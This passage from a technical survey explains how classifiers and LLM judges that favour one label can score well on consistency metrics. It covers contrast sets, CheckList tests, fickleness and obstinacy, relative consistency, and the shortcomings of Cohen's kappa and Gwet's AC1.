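The ParaNLU models that trained on little data probably stopped at the stage of giving only one label. Five per cent of δ-SNLI is still about 3,760 examples, but every model went through its training data only twice, in batches of 64, so a model with less data also updated its weights fewer times. The model with 5% of δ-SNLI made about 118 updates, and the model with 1% of δ-ATOMIC made only about nine. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the cause was too little data or too little training. More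 passes over the same examples might have been enough to get some of the models past this stage.

BERT's result on the Winograd task in *SuperGLUE* may be a similar case. The task is to decide which noun a pronoun refers to, and it has only 554 training examples. BERT scored 64.3% against 65.1% for the majority class, a difference of about one item in 146. Wang and colleagues attribute the low score mainly to the small dataset. The score alone doesn't prove that BERT always gave the same label, but it provides no evidence that BERT learned the task.

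The models that McCoy and colleagues tested had plenty of training data, but a shortcut worked on most of the relevant examples. The researchers counted 2,158 MNLI training examples in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise and the label is "entailment", and only 261 with a different label. A model that always predicts entailment for such examples is therefore right on 89% of them. About half of the exceptions have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, and a model can handle these with another shortcut, which is to treat the negation as a sign of contradiction.

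Training a model to be consistent can also push it towards constant output. Elazar and colleagues trained BERT further with a penalty for any difference between its predictions for two wordings of the same fact. The penalty only compares the model's answers with each other, so it is zero for a model that always gives the same answer. They therefore combined the penalty with BERT's ordinary training task of filling in missing words, though they also tried it without that task.

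| BERT-base | Accuracy | Consistency | All-correct rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before additional training | 45.6% | 58.2% | 27.3% |
| Penalty and ordinary task | 47.4% | 64.0% | 33.2% |
| Penalty without ordinary task | 16.9% | 80.8% | 9.1% |
| Majority baseline | 24.4% | 100% | 24.4% |

With the penalty alone, consistency rose by more than 22 points, but accuracy fell below the majority baseline. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the ordinary task keeps the model from forgetting what it knew. The model's answers still differed on about a fifth of the pairs of wordings, so it hadn't collapsed completely. But a developer who selected for consistency alone would have chosen the worst of the three versions.

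Models that receive a task through a prompt can favour one label even without training on the task. Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023), in *The ICL Consistency Test*, gave eight language models the same entailment questions in 96 set-ups, which differed in features such as the instructions and the worked examples. A model that always predicted the same label would look consistent, so they also measured the entropy of each model's predictions. Entropy is the sum of −*s*ᵢ log *s*ᵢ over all labels, where *s*ᵢ is the share of predictions that go to label *i*. It is zero when a model always predicts one label and highest when it predicts all labels equally often.

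The smaller LLaMA models' predictions had lower entropy, meaning they favoured a single label more. The predictions of the larger models and the instruction-tuned models came closer to the true distribution of labels. Weber and colleagues conclude that a lack of variety in the predictions did not cause their main results, although they may have overestimated the consistency of the smaller models without instruction tuning.

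This entropy check works best when run on each set-up separately. A model might answer "entailment" to everything under one instruction and "neutral" to everything under another. Pooling the two sets of predictions would make them look varied, even though the model's answers never depended on the question.

LLaMA and GPT-3 Curie are now old, and larger, instruction-trained models tend to show less label bias, which gives some reason to expect less of it in current models. But that trend comes from eight models from 2023, so it is weak evidence about today's systems and about small classifiers that developers train themselves. The scoring problem still occurs with newer models, since the smallest Llama 3.1 had the highest robustness score on FinQA with an accuracy of only 4%.

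## Tests in which the correct label changes

Paraphrasing doesn't change the correct label, so a classifier that always outputs the same label gets a perfect agreement rate on paraphrases. Some tests remove this advantage by adding small edits that do change the correct label, so a classifier that repeats its answer makes an error.

### Contrast sets

Gardner and colleagues built such tests for ten datasets. Researchers who knew each dataset well, in most cases its creators, took items from the test set and edited them by hand. An item and its edited versions form a contrast set. In one contrast set, "They demanded talks with local US commanders" becomes "They demanded talks with great urgency". A parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence, must attach "with" to either "talks" or "demanded". The edit changes the correct answer from "talks" to "demanded".

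These edits change the correct label but leave most of the words in place, so a classifier that relies on one of the unchanged words will assign both versions the same label and get one wrong. Gardner and colleagues recommend writing the edits without looking at any model's output, because the test would otherwise target that model's weaknesses. For most datasets, each edit took one to three minutes.

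A classifier that always gives the same label can't be right on every member of a bundle whose correct labels differ, so its all-correct rate on such bundles is zero, regardless of how many labels there are or how common its label is. If there are two labels and each item has one label-changing variant, the classifier is right on exactly one member of each pair. Its agreement rate is still 100%, but its accuracy is 50%, and an uneven class balance can't raise it.

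This guarantee covers only bundles with at least two different correct labels. Some edits in a contrast set don't change the correct label, so a bundle may have only one. An evaluator who wants to exclude classifiers that always predict the same label should score those bundles separately.

| Dataset | Task | Accuracy, original test | Accuracy, edited items | All-correct rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
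| PERSPECTRUM | Does an opinion support a claim? | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% |
| IMDb | Is a film review positive? | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions on a passage | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| MATRES | Which of two events came first? | 73.2% | 63.3% | 40.6% |
| NLVR2 | Is a sentence true of two images? | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |
| UD English | Where does a phrase attach? | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% |

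The models are from 2020 or earlier. Their all-correct rates are not directly comparable across datasets, partly because BoolQ bundles have almost six items on average, while the IMDb, PERSPECTRUM and parsing bundles have two. The edited items don't seem to be harder in IMDb and PERSPECTRUM, where people's accuracy on them was within about a point of their accuracy on the originals, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the models' drop on those datasets.

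The parser comes closest to one-label behaviour. Gardner and colleagues conclude that it is "almost always unable to change its attachment" and that, for a phrase such as "demanded talks with", it has a fixed preference for one of the two words. The published figures suggest a somewhat weaker conclusion. If both accuracies refer to the same 150 sentences, the parser was right on both versions of 17% of them, on exactly one version of 76%, and on neither version of 7%. With two plausible attachments, being right exactly once means giving the same answer twice, so the parser kept its answer in about three-quarters of cases. In the 7% where it was wrong on both versions, it changed its answer in the wrong direction.

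A low score on a contrast set shows that a model has failed to learn a distinction. Gardner and colleagues point out that a high score proves less, because nobody can write every relevant edit of an item.

### Why both kinds of variant are necessary

Suppose a two-label classifier changes its answer after every edit. It should do this when the edit changes the correct label. If it is right on 80% of the originals, it is therefore right on both members of 80% of the label-changing pairs, and a contrast set does not reveal the problem. On paraphrase pairs, where the correct label stays the same, it always gets one member wrong.

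The table compares this classifier with three others on balanced data with two labels. A triple consists of an original, a paraphrase and a variant whose correct label differs from the original's.

| Classifier | All-correct rate, paraphrase pairs | All-correct rate, label-changing pairs | All-correct rate, triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives one label | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Changes after every edit, right on half the originals | 0% | 50% | 0% |
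| Tosses a coin for each item | 25% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A real classifier isn't told which version of an item is the original, but it can still behave like the one in the second row. Suppose it treats any "not" as a sign of contradiction. If every edit in the test adds "not" to a hypothesis that followed from the premise, the classifier will score very well on the edited items. To detect this, the evaluator needs other items in which a negation leaves the meaning unchanged.

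*CondaQA*, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages that contain negation, combines both kinds of edit. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) explains that crowd workers edited each passage in three ways: they paraphrased the negation, changed what it applied to, and removed it. The main score, group consistency, is an all-correct rate that researchers still use, for example in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026).

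Another option is to score each kind of edit separately. *SemEval-2024 Task 2* (2024), a competition on entailment in clinical trial reports, uses "consistency" for edits that preserve the meaning and "faithfulness" for edits that change it. According to the formulas in *DKE-Research at SemEval-2024 Task 2* (2024), one competitor's report, consistency increases when the prediction stays the same and faithfulness increases when it changes. A classifier that always predicts the same label therefore scores 1 on consistency and 0 on faithfulness, while one whose prediction changes after every edit scores 0 on consistency and 1 on faithfulness.

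These two scores have to stay separate because a pooled score would depend on the mix of edits. The test set contains 4,136 edits that alter the meaning and 864 that preserve it, so a classifier that always changes its label would score 83% overall and one that always gives the same label would score 17%. If the proportions were reversed, the one-label classifier would score higher.

### Invariance and directional tests

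*Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) organises similar checks into a general method. An invariance test applies an edit that should not affect the prediction, such as replacing one city with another in a complaint about an airline. A directional test applies an edit that should change the prediction in a known way. CheckList also includes minimum functionality tests, which are small sets of simple labelled examples.

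Invariance and directional tests compare two predictions with each other, so they work on unlabelled text. This saves the work of labelling, but a classifier can pass the tests even when its predictions are wrong. For example, a classifier that assigns the same label to every input passes every invariance test.

A model that always gives the same score can also pass some directional tests. In one, Ribeiro and colleagues add a negative phrase, such as "You are lame", to a tweet about an airline, and the model fails only if its sentiment score rises by more than 0.1. The test did reveal a fault in Google's commercial sentiment model, which failed in 34.6% of cases, but passing it is not evidence that a model detected the negative phrase.

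Other directional tests specify the correct label for the edited item. One test for pairs of Quora questions replaces a name in only one of the questions, which should make the pair "not duplicate". BERT failed this test on 35.1% of pairs. Another test pairs a question with its own paraphrase, so the label should be "duplicate". BERT failed that one on 69.0% of pairs. An evaluator needs both tests to rule out classifiers that always give the same answer. One that always answers "not duplicate" would never fail the first test and would always fail the second, and one that always answers "duplicate" would do the reverse.

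CheckList's negation tests show that a model can pass every test with a label-changing edit and still handle negation badly. RoBERTa made no errors on pairs such as "How can I become a person who is not biased?" and "How can I become a biased person?", which are not duplicates. But it failed on 88.6% of pairs in which, for example, one question asks how to become "a positive person" and the other asks how to become "a person who is not negative". Ribeiro and colleagues count these pairs as duplicates.

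A classifier can also change its label when it should and still get both labels wrong. "Does Anna love Benjamin?" and "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?" mean the same, but RoBERTa labelled 98.6% of such pairs as different in meaning. "Does Danielle support Alyssa?" and "Is Danielle supported by Alyssa?" differ in meaning, but it labelled all such pairs as the same. A score that only counted whether the label differed between the two kinds of pair would have been close to perfect.

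BERT and RoBERTa were both about 91% accurate on ordinary Quora pairs. Gupta and colleagues later ran the Quora tests on 19 models with up to 13 billion parameters. All were more than 89% accurate on the standard data, but each reached 95% accuracy on fewer than 45% of the tests. Larger models generally did better, but the gains levelled off.

### Fickleness and obstinacy

In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) call over-reaction "fickleness" and under-reaction "obstinacy". Both errors require the classifier to label the original correctly. A fickle error occurs when it then changes its label after an edit that preserves the correct label, and an obstinate error occurs when it keeps its label after an edit that changes the correct label. A classifier that gives every input the same label therefore has a fickle error rate of 0% and an obstinate error rate of 100%.

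In one example, BERT correctly labelled two questions about the difference between analog and digital systems as duplicates. When "digital" became "digitized" in one question, BERT switched to "non-duplicate" with 92.3% confidence. When "difference" became "sameness", BERT kept the label "duplicate" with 97.6% confidence.

Chen and colleagues tested whether reducing fickle errors increases obstinate ones. They trained BERT and RoBERTa with SAFER, a method that randomly replaces words with synonyms during training so that the model learns to ignore such changes. They then attacked the models with synonyms to cause fickle errors and with antonyms to cause obstinate ones. Each cell gives the percentage of synonym attacks that succeeded, followed by the percentage for antonym attacks.

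| Model and dataset | Normal training | SAFER | A2T | Balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MNLI | 36.6 / 57.5 | 10.6 / 63.3 | 21.7 / 56.5 | 25.7 / 34.3 |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 30.9 / 55.9 | 10.0 / 67.2 | 19.8 / 56.8 | 27.5 / 33.0 |
| BERT, QQP | 21.2 / 44.9 | 4.8 / 50.1 | 14.7 / 36.3 | 15.7 / 16.2 |
| RoBERTa, QQP | 18.9 / 40.5 | 4.9 / 46.1 | 13.0 / 42.4 | 16.9 / 13.0 |

SAFER cut synonym failures by more than two-thirds in every row, while antonym failures rose by 5 to 11 points. Accuracy on the original items changed by less than two points. An evaluator who tested only accuracy and paraphrases would see a large improvement and miss the rise in antonym failures.

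Chen and colleagues attribute the trade-off to how the model represents sentences internally. SAFER trains the model to give the same label to everything near the original, but a sentence with an antonym can lie nearer to the original than a harmless rewording. Their balanced training therefore pulls synonym versions closer to the original and pushes antonym versions away. It reduced both kinds of failure compared with normal training, although SAFER remained better against synonyms. Training and testing used the same type of antonym edit, so the improvement may not extend to other changes of meaning.

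The evidence for a general trade-off is mixed. A2T, a more conventional method that trains on edits designed to fool the model, also reduced synonym failures in every row. Antonym failures fell in both BERT rows and rose by only one or two points in the RoBERTa rows. Chen and colleagues attacked the SAFER-trained models by adding or removing negation and found a trade-off on QQP but no significant one on MNLI.

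Chen and colleagues also did not check the label of each item individually after the antonym edits. They left out "neutral" items, where an antonym may not change the label, but they acknowledge that the problem can occur elsewhere. For example, if "great" weather becomes "bad" in one half of a premise, a hypothesis that depends only on the other half still follows. A model that correctly keeps its label on such an item counts as obstinate. Some of SAFER's increase could therefore be correct behaviour, though probably not all of it.

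### Results with newer models

Gupta and colleagues ran the text-based contrast sets on Flan-T5-11B, which had already been trained on the training sets of most of the tasks. Its all-correct rate remained well below its accuracy on the original examples, and asking the model to reason step by step did not raise the rate on any dataset. On some datasets, including BoolQ, it was more accurate than the 2020 models but no more consistent.

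Under-reaction also occurs in models from 2026. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) asked models for an answer and then for an alternative under negation. The models changed their answers only 28.9–62.6% of the time and often repeated the original. The paper reports this problem even in GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. The six open models were less likely to change an answer when they had been more confident in it. The models had to produce their own answers, so these rates don't transfer directly to classifiers that choose between two or three labels. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4's consistency over families of related logic questions was 86.6% overall but 50% for nested negation.

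*Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (Yadav and Bhardwaj, 2026) presents a more conventional contrast set, which tests the detection of misogyny in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. One sentence reports that somebody called a woman a slur, and the other says that calling a woman by that slur is wrong. Only the first counts as misogynistic, but a program that checks for the slur gives both the same label.

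Five simple classifiers had accuracies of 77–85% on all 416 items and were right on both members of 53–71% of the 163 pairs. The second most accurate, at 82.5%, was right on both members of 58.9% of pairs, while a word-list classifier with 76.7% accuracy reached 62.6%. Yadav and Bhardwaj conclude that accuracy and consistency rank the models differently. However, their accuracy figure includes 90 neutral sentences that belong to no pair, and these may account for some of the difference. Measuring accuracy on the paired items alone would show whether they do.

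A frontier language model was right on every pair. Yadav and Bhardwaj call this an "author-model ceiling" and provide separate software for independent tests, so the score is best read as an upper limit. They also treat the score as independent confirmation of their labels. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) uses pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences to identify a risk in this practice. If the model that checks the labels and the model under test prefer the same sentences, the check tends to keep the pairs that the tested model will get right. Human judgements avoid this bias but cost more.

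### Relative consistency

The all-correct rate depends on accuracy, so it is hard to compare between models of different accuracy. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (Johnson and Marasović, 2023) proposes a measure called relative consistency, which compares a model's all-correct rate with the rates from all the ways it could have reached the same accuracy.

Suppose a test has *n* pairs of items, and a classifier answers *a* of the 2*n* items correctly. Let *c* be the number of pairs in which it answers both items correctly. As with agreement, accuracy limits the possible values of *c*, which is at most *a*/2, rounded down, and at least *a* − *n* or zero, whichever is larger.

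Next, we count the patterns of right and wrong answers. Write C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. There are C(2*n*, *a*) patterns with *a* right answers. The number of these with exactly *c* fully correct pairs is

C(*n*, *c*) × C(*n* − *c*, *a* − 2*c*) × 2^(*a* − 2*c*).

The first factor counts the ways to choose the fully correct pairs. The second counts the ways to place the remaining *a* − 2*c* right answers in different pairs, so that no other pair is fully correct. The last counts the choices of which member of each of those pairs is right.

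Finally, relative consistency adds up the patterns with *c* or fewer fully correct pairs and divides by the total. It is the share of equally accurate patterns whose all-correct rate is no higher than the model's. (The paper's abstract describes the score the other way round, as the probability that an equally accurate model would do better, but the formula gives the share just described.)

With four pairs and four right answers, there are C(8, 4) = 70 patterns.

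| Fully correct pairs | Patterns | Relative consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 1 × 16 = 16 | 16/70 = 23% |
| 1 | 4 × 3 × 4 = 48 | 64/70 = 91% |
| 2 | 6 × 1 × 1 = 6 | 70/70 = 100% |

If there are two labels and the correct one changes within each of the four pairs, a classifier that always predicts the same label gets one item right in each pair. It gets no pair fully correct, so its relative consistency is 23%. This falls to 0.6% with ten pairs and practically zero with a hundred.

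In a test of four paraphrase pairs, two with each correct label, the one-label classifier again gets four answers right. These answers make up two fully correct pairs, so its relative consistency under the same formula is 100%. Its accuracy is the same in both tests, but only the first, in which the correct label changes within each pair, reveals the classifier's flaw.

Johnson and Marasović developed the score for contrast sets, but they also applied it to the paraphrase edits in CondaQA. They trained eight versions of a question-answering model, and all eight had a relative consistency of 100% on pairs of an original and a paraphrase. The results for one version were:

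| Edit to the original passage | Accuracy | All-correct rate | Relative consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase the negation | 66.3% | 58.2% | 100% |
| Change what is negated | 66.8% | 42.9% | 17.1% |
| Remove the negation | 67.1% | 42.4% | 10.1% |

This version's relative consistency was 99.9% for whole bundles, despite low scores on two of the three edits. Johnson and Marasović warn that a high score on one pair in a bundle can produce a high score for the whole bundle, and recommend working with pairs.

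### What relative consistency adds to a comparison

Relative consistency can rank the worse of two models higher. Johnson and Marasović imagine two models tested on 100 pairs. The first has an accuracy of 65% and an all-correct rate of 45%, and the second has 75% and 55%. They point out that the second is better to use, but its relative consistency is 37.1%, compared with 93.0% for the first.

The average over all patterns makes the reason easier to see. At 65% accuracy, an average of 42.1 pairs are fully correct, so the first model's 45 is slightly above it. At 75% accuracy, the average is 56.2, so the second model's 55 is slightly below. Johnson and Marasović suggest that this difference matters when comparing training methods, because the first method seems to make a model more likely to get whole pairs right.

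However, relative consistency depends on the number of pairs as well as on the model. If each model kept its percentages on a test of 1,000 pairs, their scores would be over 99.9% and about 2%. Like a significance test, the score indicates how surprising a result would be if the right answers fell at random. A large test can therefore make a tiny difference look decisive.

This affects how to read their reanalysis of four of the earlier contrast sets. ROPES tests reasoning about cause and effect, and MC-TACO tests common sense about time. The same counting formula gives the values in the average column.

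| Dataset | Pairs | Accuracy | All-correct rate | Average over all patterns | Relative consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UD English | 150 | 55.3% | 17.3% | 30.5% | about 0% |
| ROPES | 974 | 40.1% | 17.6% | 16.1% | 97.8% |
| PERSPECTRUM | 217 | 88.0% | 78.8% | 77.4% | 97.6% |
| MC-TACO | 646 | 26.0% | 8.0% | 6.7% | 95.2% |

The comparison between the parser and the ROPES model is the most useful. Their all-correct rates are almost equal, but the parser's is 13 points below the average for its accuracy, which is consistent with its tendency to repeat one attachment. The other three models' rates are only about 1.5 points above average. Johnson and Marasović infer that the MC-TACO model has "generalized well" within the few cases it gets right, but the difference between 8.0% and 6.7% is weak evidence for that.

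They averaged Gardner and colleagues' figures for the original test and the edited items to get the accuracies, assuming that the originals in the pairs were as easy as the full test set. The IMDb figures show that this assumption can be wrong. If the accuracies on the two halves of the pairs were 93.8% and 84.2%, the all-correct rate would be at least 78.0%, but the published rate is 77.8%, so the 93.8% must have been measured on a different set of reviews.

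The counting formula also treats every pattern as equally likely, which assumes that all items are equally difficult, and Johnson and Marasović acknowledge that this is false in practice. As with Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' random baseline, a mix of easy and hard pairs raises the score even if the model has no tendency to be consistent. On label-changing pairs, a preference for one label lowers the score because it leads the model to get one item in each pair right and the other wrong. A middling score can come from both effects at once, so the score should appear beside the all-correct rate, the number of pairs and the type of edit.

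### Swapped answer order

Whether an edit changes the correct label can depend on what counts as the label. Developers often use a language model to judge which of two answers to a question is better. To check whether the order affects its decision, they swap the answers and ask again. The swap changes the correct label if the label is the position of the better answer, but not if it is the answer itself.

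A judge that always picks the first answer will choose a different answer when the two are swapped. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) counts a judge as consistent only if its second verdict is the logical inverse of its first. Repeating the prompt without swapping the answers would not reveal the problem. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) points out that a judge that always favours the first position would have a perfect score for repeatability and the greatest possible position bias.

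Swapping the order of two answers changes the correct label if it is "first" or "second", but not if it is "tie". A judge that always outputs "tie" is therefore consistent on every pair and passes the swap test, although it never identifies a better answer.

Allowing ties also changes what a guessing judge would score. *mimeo* (2026), which compares several judges, cautions that position consistency can't be measured against 50% when a judge may call a tie. Suppose a judge ignores the answers and says "first", "second" and "tie" with probabilities *f*, *s* and *t*. It is consistent if it says "first" and then "second", "second" and then "first", or "tie" twice, so its expected consistency is

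2*fs* + *t*².

When the two answers a judge compares swap positions, its verdict should switch from "first" to "second" or the reverse, and a tie should stay a tie. A judge that guesses at random each time, with no ties and no preference for either position, is consistent in this sense 50% of the time. If it calls a tie 90% of the time and splits the rest evenly between the two positions, it is consistent 81.5% of the time. If it always says "first", its consistency is zero.

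Requiring the right answer in both orders removes this loophole. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) uses this rule under the name "consistent accuracy", which is the all-correct rate for swapped pairs. When every item has one better answer, a judge that always picks the first answer and one that always outputs "tie" both score zero. If the two answers to some items are equally good, the evaluator has to report those items separately, because a judge that always outputs "tie" gets all of them right.

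## Correcting agreement for chance

A judge that calls a tie 90% of the time will mostly agree with itself, even if it guesses. The same is true of any classifier that strongly favours one label, because two sets of answers consisting mainly of the same label will often match by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how far the agreement exceeds what the label frequencies alone would produce.

### Kappa between two sets of predictions

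Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960 for two people who label the same items. To test a classifier under rewording, an evaluator compares its labels for the originals with its labels for the variants. The formula is

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

The observed agreement, *p*ₒ, is the agreement rate. To get the expected agreement, *p*ₑ, the evaluator multiplies each label's share among the originals by its share among the variants and adds up the products. Kappa is 1 if all the labels match, 0 if they match as often as expected, and negative if they match less often.

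The table shows two models that each changed their label on 8 of 100 pairs.

| Label on original, then on variant | Balanced model | Lopsided model |
|---|---|---|
| Entailed, entailed | 46 | 91 |
| Entailed, not entailed | 4 | 4 |
| Not entailed, entailed | 4 | 4 |
| Not entailed, not entailed | 46 | 1 |
| Observed agreement | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Expected agreement | 0.50 | 0.905 |
| Kappa | 0.84 | 0.16 |

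The balanced model gives each label half the time, so its expected agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 and its kappa is 0.42/0.50 = 0.84. The lopsided model answers "entailed" 95 times in each version, so its expected agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905 and its kappa is 0.015/0.095 ≈ 0.16. It answers "not entailed" to at least one version in nine pairs, but to both versions in only one of them.

Error consistency has the same formula, but its expected agreement depends on how often the classifier is right, not on which labels it gives. A classifier that always gives the same label can therefore get a perfect score on balanced data.

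Kappa could help explain the results for GPT-3 Curie, which had a P_C of about 89% and an accuracy near 50% on some ParaNLU problems. If Curie ignored the text and gave one label at random 94% of the time, its kappa would be about zero. If it used both labels equally often and repeated its mistakes, the same P_C would give a kappa of 0.78.

### The undefined case

A strict one-label classifier has an observed agreement of 1 and an expected agreement of 1, so its kappa is 0/0. In this case, the *cohen_kappa_score* function in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, returns "not a number" with a warning. Since version 1.9, users can choose a value between −1 and 1 for it to return instead.

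When a classifier gives every input the same label, kappa is undefined, and no value is obviously the right one to assign, because changing one or two labels can make kappa 0, 1 or slightly negative. Suppose there are 100 originals, each with one variant. If the classifier labels one variant "not entailed" and everything else "entailed", kappa is 0. If it labels both members of one pair "not entailed" and everything else "entailed", kappa is 1. If it labels one original and the variant of a different original "not entailed" and everything else "entailed", kappa is −0.01.

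It seems better to report the value as undefined and show how often the classifier gave each label than to replace the value or leave it out. Replacing it with 1 would give a perfect score to a classifier that ignored its input, and replacing it with 0 would suggest that the classifier had guessed. Leaving it out of an average over several tasks would hide the tasks on which the classifier gave only one label.

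### The ICL Consistency Test and newer measurements

Weber and colleagues made kappa the main score of their 2023 test of in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from worked examples in its prompt. They drew 600 items each from ANLI and MNLI and prepared every item in 96 set-ups, which makes 57,600 prompts per dataset. The set-ups combine seven choices, such as whether the prompt has two or five worked examples and whether those examples all have the same label or a random mix of labels. For each choice, kappa measures agreement between the model's predictions under the two options while the other choices stay fixed.

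They tested four sizes of LLaMA on the ANLI items, each before and after training to follow instructions. The highest kappa for any choice was 0.75. The instruction-trained models were generally more consistent, and consistency improved with size only among them. Some instructions with similarly high accuracy led to very different predictions, which comparing accuracies would not have shown.

Their entropy check suggested that a preference for one label might have inflated the kappa of the smaller models without instruction training. When kappa compares just two set-ups, it discounts a shared preference for one label, so the preference inflates kappa much less than raw agreement. But pooling several set-ups causes the same problem for kappa as for entropy. Suppose a model always answers "entailment" under one instruction and "neutral" under another. An evaluator who pools both instructions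 to measure the effect of the number of worked examples will find 100% agreement, 50% expected agreement and a kappa of 1. Kappa calculated separately for each instruction would be undefined (0/0).

The closest recent counterpart is Murin's (2026) *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*. Murin had GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-nano fill in 17 fields, such as whether the patient had been in shock, for each of 1,500 hospital discharge notes. The possible answers were "yes", "no" and "not documented". Murin used three prompts that requested the same information in different forms (continuous prose, evidence first, and a questionnaire) and turned off random sampling.

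| | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Median kappa between prompts, three labels | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Median kappa after merging "no" and "not documented" | 0.81 | 0.91 |

Murin chose kappa because "not documented" was by far the most common answer in most fields, which would have made raw agreement look high. In a larger sample, 68.6% of the disagreements were between "no" and "not documented", so the models' repeated answers differed mostly on whether a note ruled something out or did not mention it. The larger model's advantage appeared only after these two answers were merged.

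Merging labels cannot lower the agreement rate, but it can lower kappa, because it also raises the agreement expected by chance. Kappa fell in this way in a few of Murin's fields, including the one for do-not-resuscitate orders. A kappa for two labels is therefore not simply a more lenient version of a kappa for three.

Murin also left out any field with fewer than 10 "yes" answers across the prompts, since kappa is unstable when a label is that rare. In the lopsided model's table, for example, if one of the eight flips had been a second agreement on "not entailed", kappa would have been 0.33 instead of 0.16. The filter is reasonable, and it removed only one field from the comparison of the two models. But it would remove a field for which a model always answered "not documented", so readers need to know which fields it removed.

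These scores describe how the models responded to different instructions, not to reworded notes. Studies that repeat an identical prompt are narrower still, estimating only random variation. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026) ran each prompt three times and calculated Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets of labels. It was typically above 0.8 for models larger than Llama 8B. This estimate is useful, but a model could score 1 and still change its answer whenever somebody rephrased the question.

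### The kappa paradox

The main objection to kappa is that a label may be common in the predictions because it is common in the data. Suppose 95 of 100 messages are harmless, and a classifier gives the same label to both versions of 98 of them: "harmless" to 94 and "harmful" to 4. If all those labels are right, its accuracy across both versions is 99%. Its kappa is 0.79, whereas a classifier with two flips that used both labels equally often would have a kappa of 0.96. Each flip lowers kappa by about 0.1 for the first classifier and 0.02 for the second.

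Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, trace it to two 1990 papers by Feinstein and Cicchetti and give an extreme case. Two raters both answer "yes" for 90 of 100 items and disagree on the other 10, five each way. They agree on 90% of the items, but the agreement expected by chance is 90.5%, so kappa is −0.05. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017), the paradox tends to appear once one outcome makes up more than 60% of cases, as it does in both MRPC and QQP.

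It also affects work with current models. *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods* (2026) had three language models each label the kind of reasoning in a set of arguments three times. It used Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, and warns that alpha makes legal and everyday arguments look less reliably labelled than the rest, even though raw agreement on them was the highest. This happens because one kind of reasoning dominates those arguments.

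Feinstein and Cicchetti described a related paradox, in which kappa is higher when the two raters use the labels at different rates. In one of Shankar and Bangdiwala's examples, two raters agree on 60% of items and both answer "yes" 60% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.17. In another, agreement is also 60%, but one rater answers "yes" 75% of the time and the other 45%, and kappa rises to 0.24. If each pair of raters were a single classifier before and after paraphrasing, the second classifier would score better even though paraphrasing had shifted its answers heavily towards "no".

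The first paradox is partly useful for evaluating a classifier. The lopsided model's low kappa reflects a real weakness, because rewording almost always changed its rarer label. If that label is the one that matters, such as "harmful", 92% agreement makes the model look more reliable than it is. However, kappa alone can't show whether a low score comes from an unstable rare label or from a few changes among very few rare cases.

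Cicchetti and Feinstein suggested reporting agreement separately for each label. Agreement on "not entailed" is twice the number of pairs in which both members received that label, divided by the number of times the model gave it. The lopsided model gave it 10 times, including to both members of one pair, so its agreement on that label is 20%. For the harmful messages, the same calculation gives 80%. These figures explain the difference between the two kappas better than any single corrected score.

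### Gwet's AC1

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, proposes a different correction, AC1. He assumes that a rater either knows the right label or guesses by tossing a coin. Two raters can then agree by chance only on items where at least one guesses, and on those items they agree half the time.

The share of guessed items is unknown, so Gwet estimates it from the label frequencies. Let *p* be the average share of one label across the two sets of answers. His estimate is 4*p*(1 − *p*), which is 1 if both labels are equally common and 0 if only one label appears. Half of this is the chance agreement, so

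AC1 = [*p*ₒ − 2*p*(1 − *p*)] / [1 − 2*p*(1 − *p*)].

For a one-label classifier, *p* is 1 and the chance agreement is zero, so AC1 is a perfect 1.

| Predictions on 100 pairs | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Agreement on the rarer label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced model (46, 4, 4, 46) | 92% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 92% |
| Lopsided model (91, 4, 4, 1) | 92% | 0.16 | 0.91 | 20% |
| Harmful-message classifier (94, 1, 1, 4) | 98% | 0.79 | 0.98 | 80% |
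| One-label classifier (100, 0, 0, 0) | 100% | undefined | 1 | undefined |

AC1 removes the penalty on the harmful-message classifier, but it also gives the lopsided model a higher score than the balanced one. Even a model that ignored the text and answered "entailed" at random 95% of the time would have an expected AC1 of about 0.90.

Vach and Gerke (2023) explain in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* why the two scores move in opposite directions. If two raters each use a label with frequency *p* and answer independently, they disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). AC1 therefore compares the observed agreement with an expected disagreement, which shrinks as one label becomes more dominant. In their example, two raters each answer "yes" 90% of the time and disagree as often as those frequencies allow. They still agree on 80% of the items, which gives an AC1 of 0.76 and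 a kappa of −0.11.

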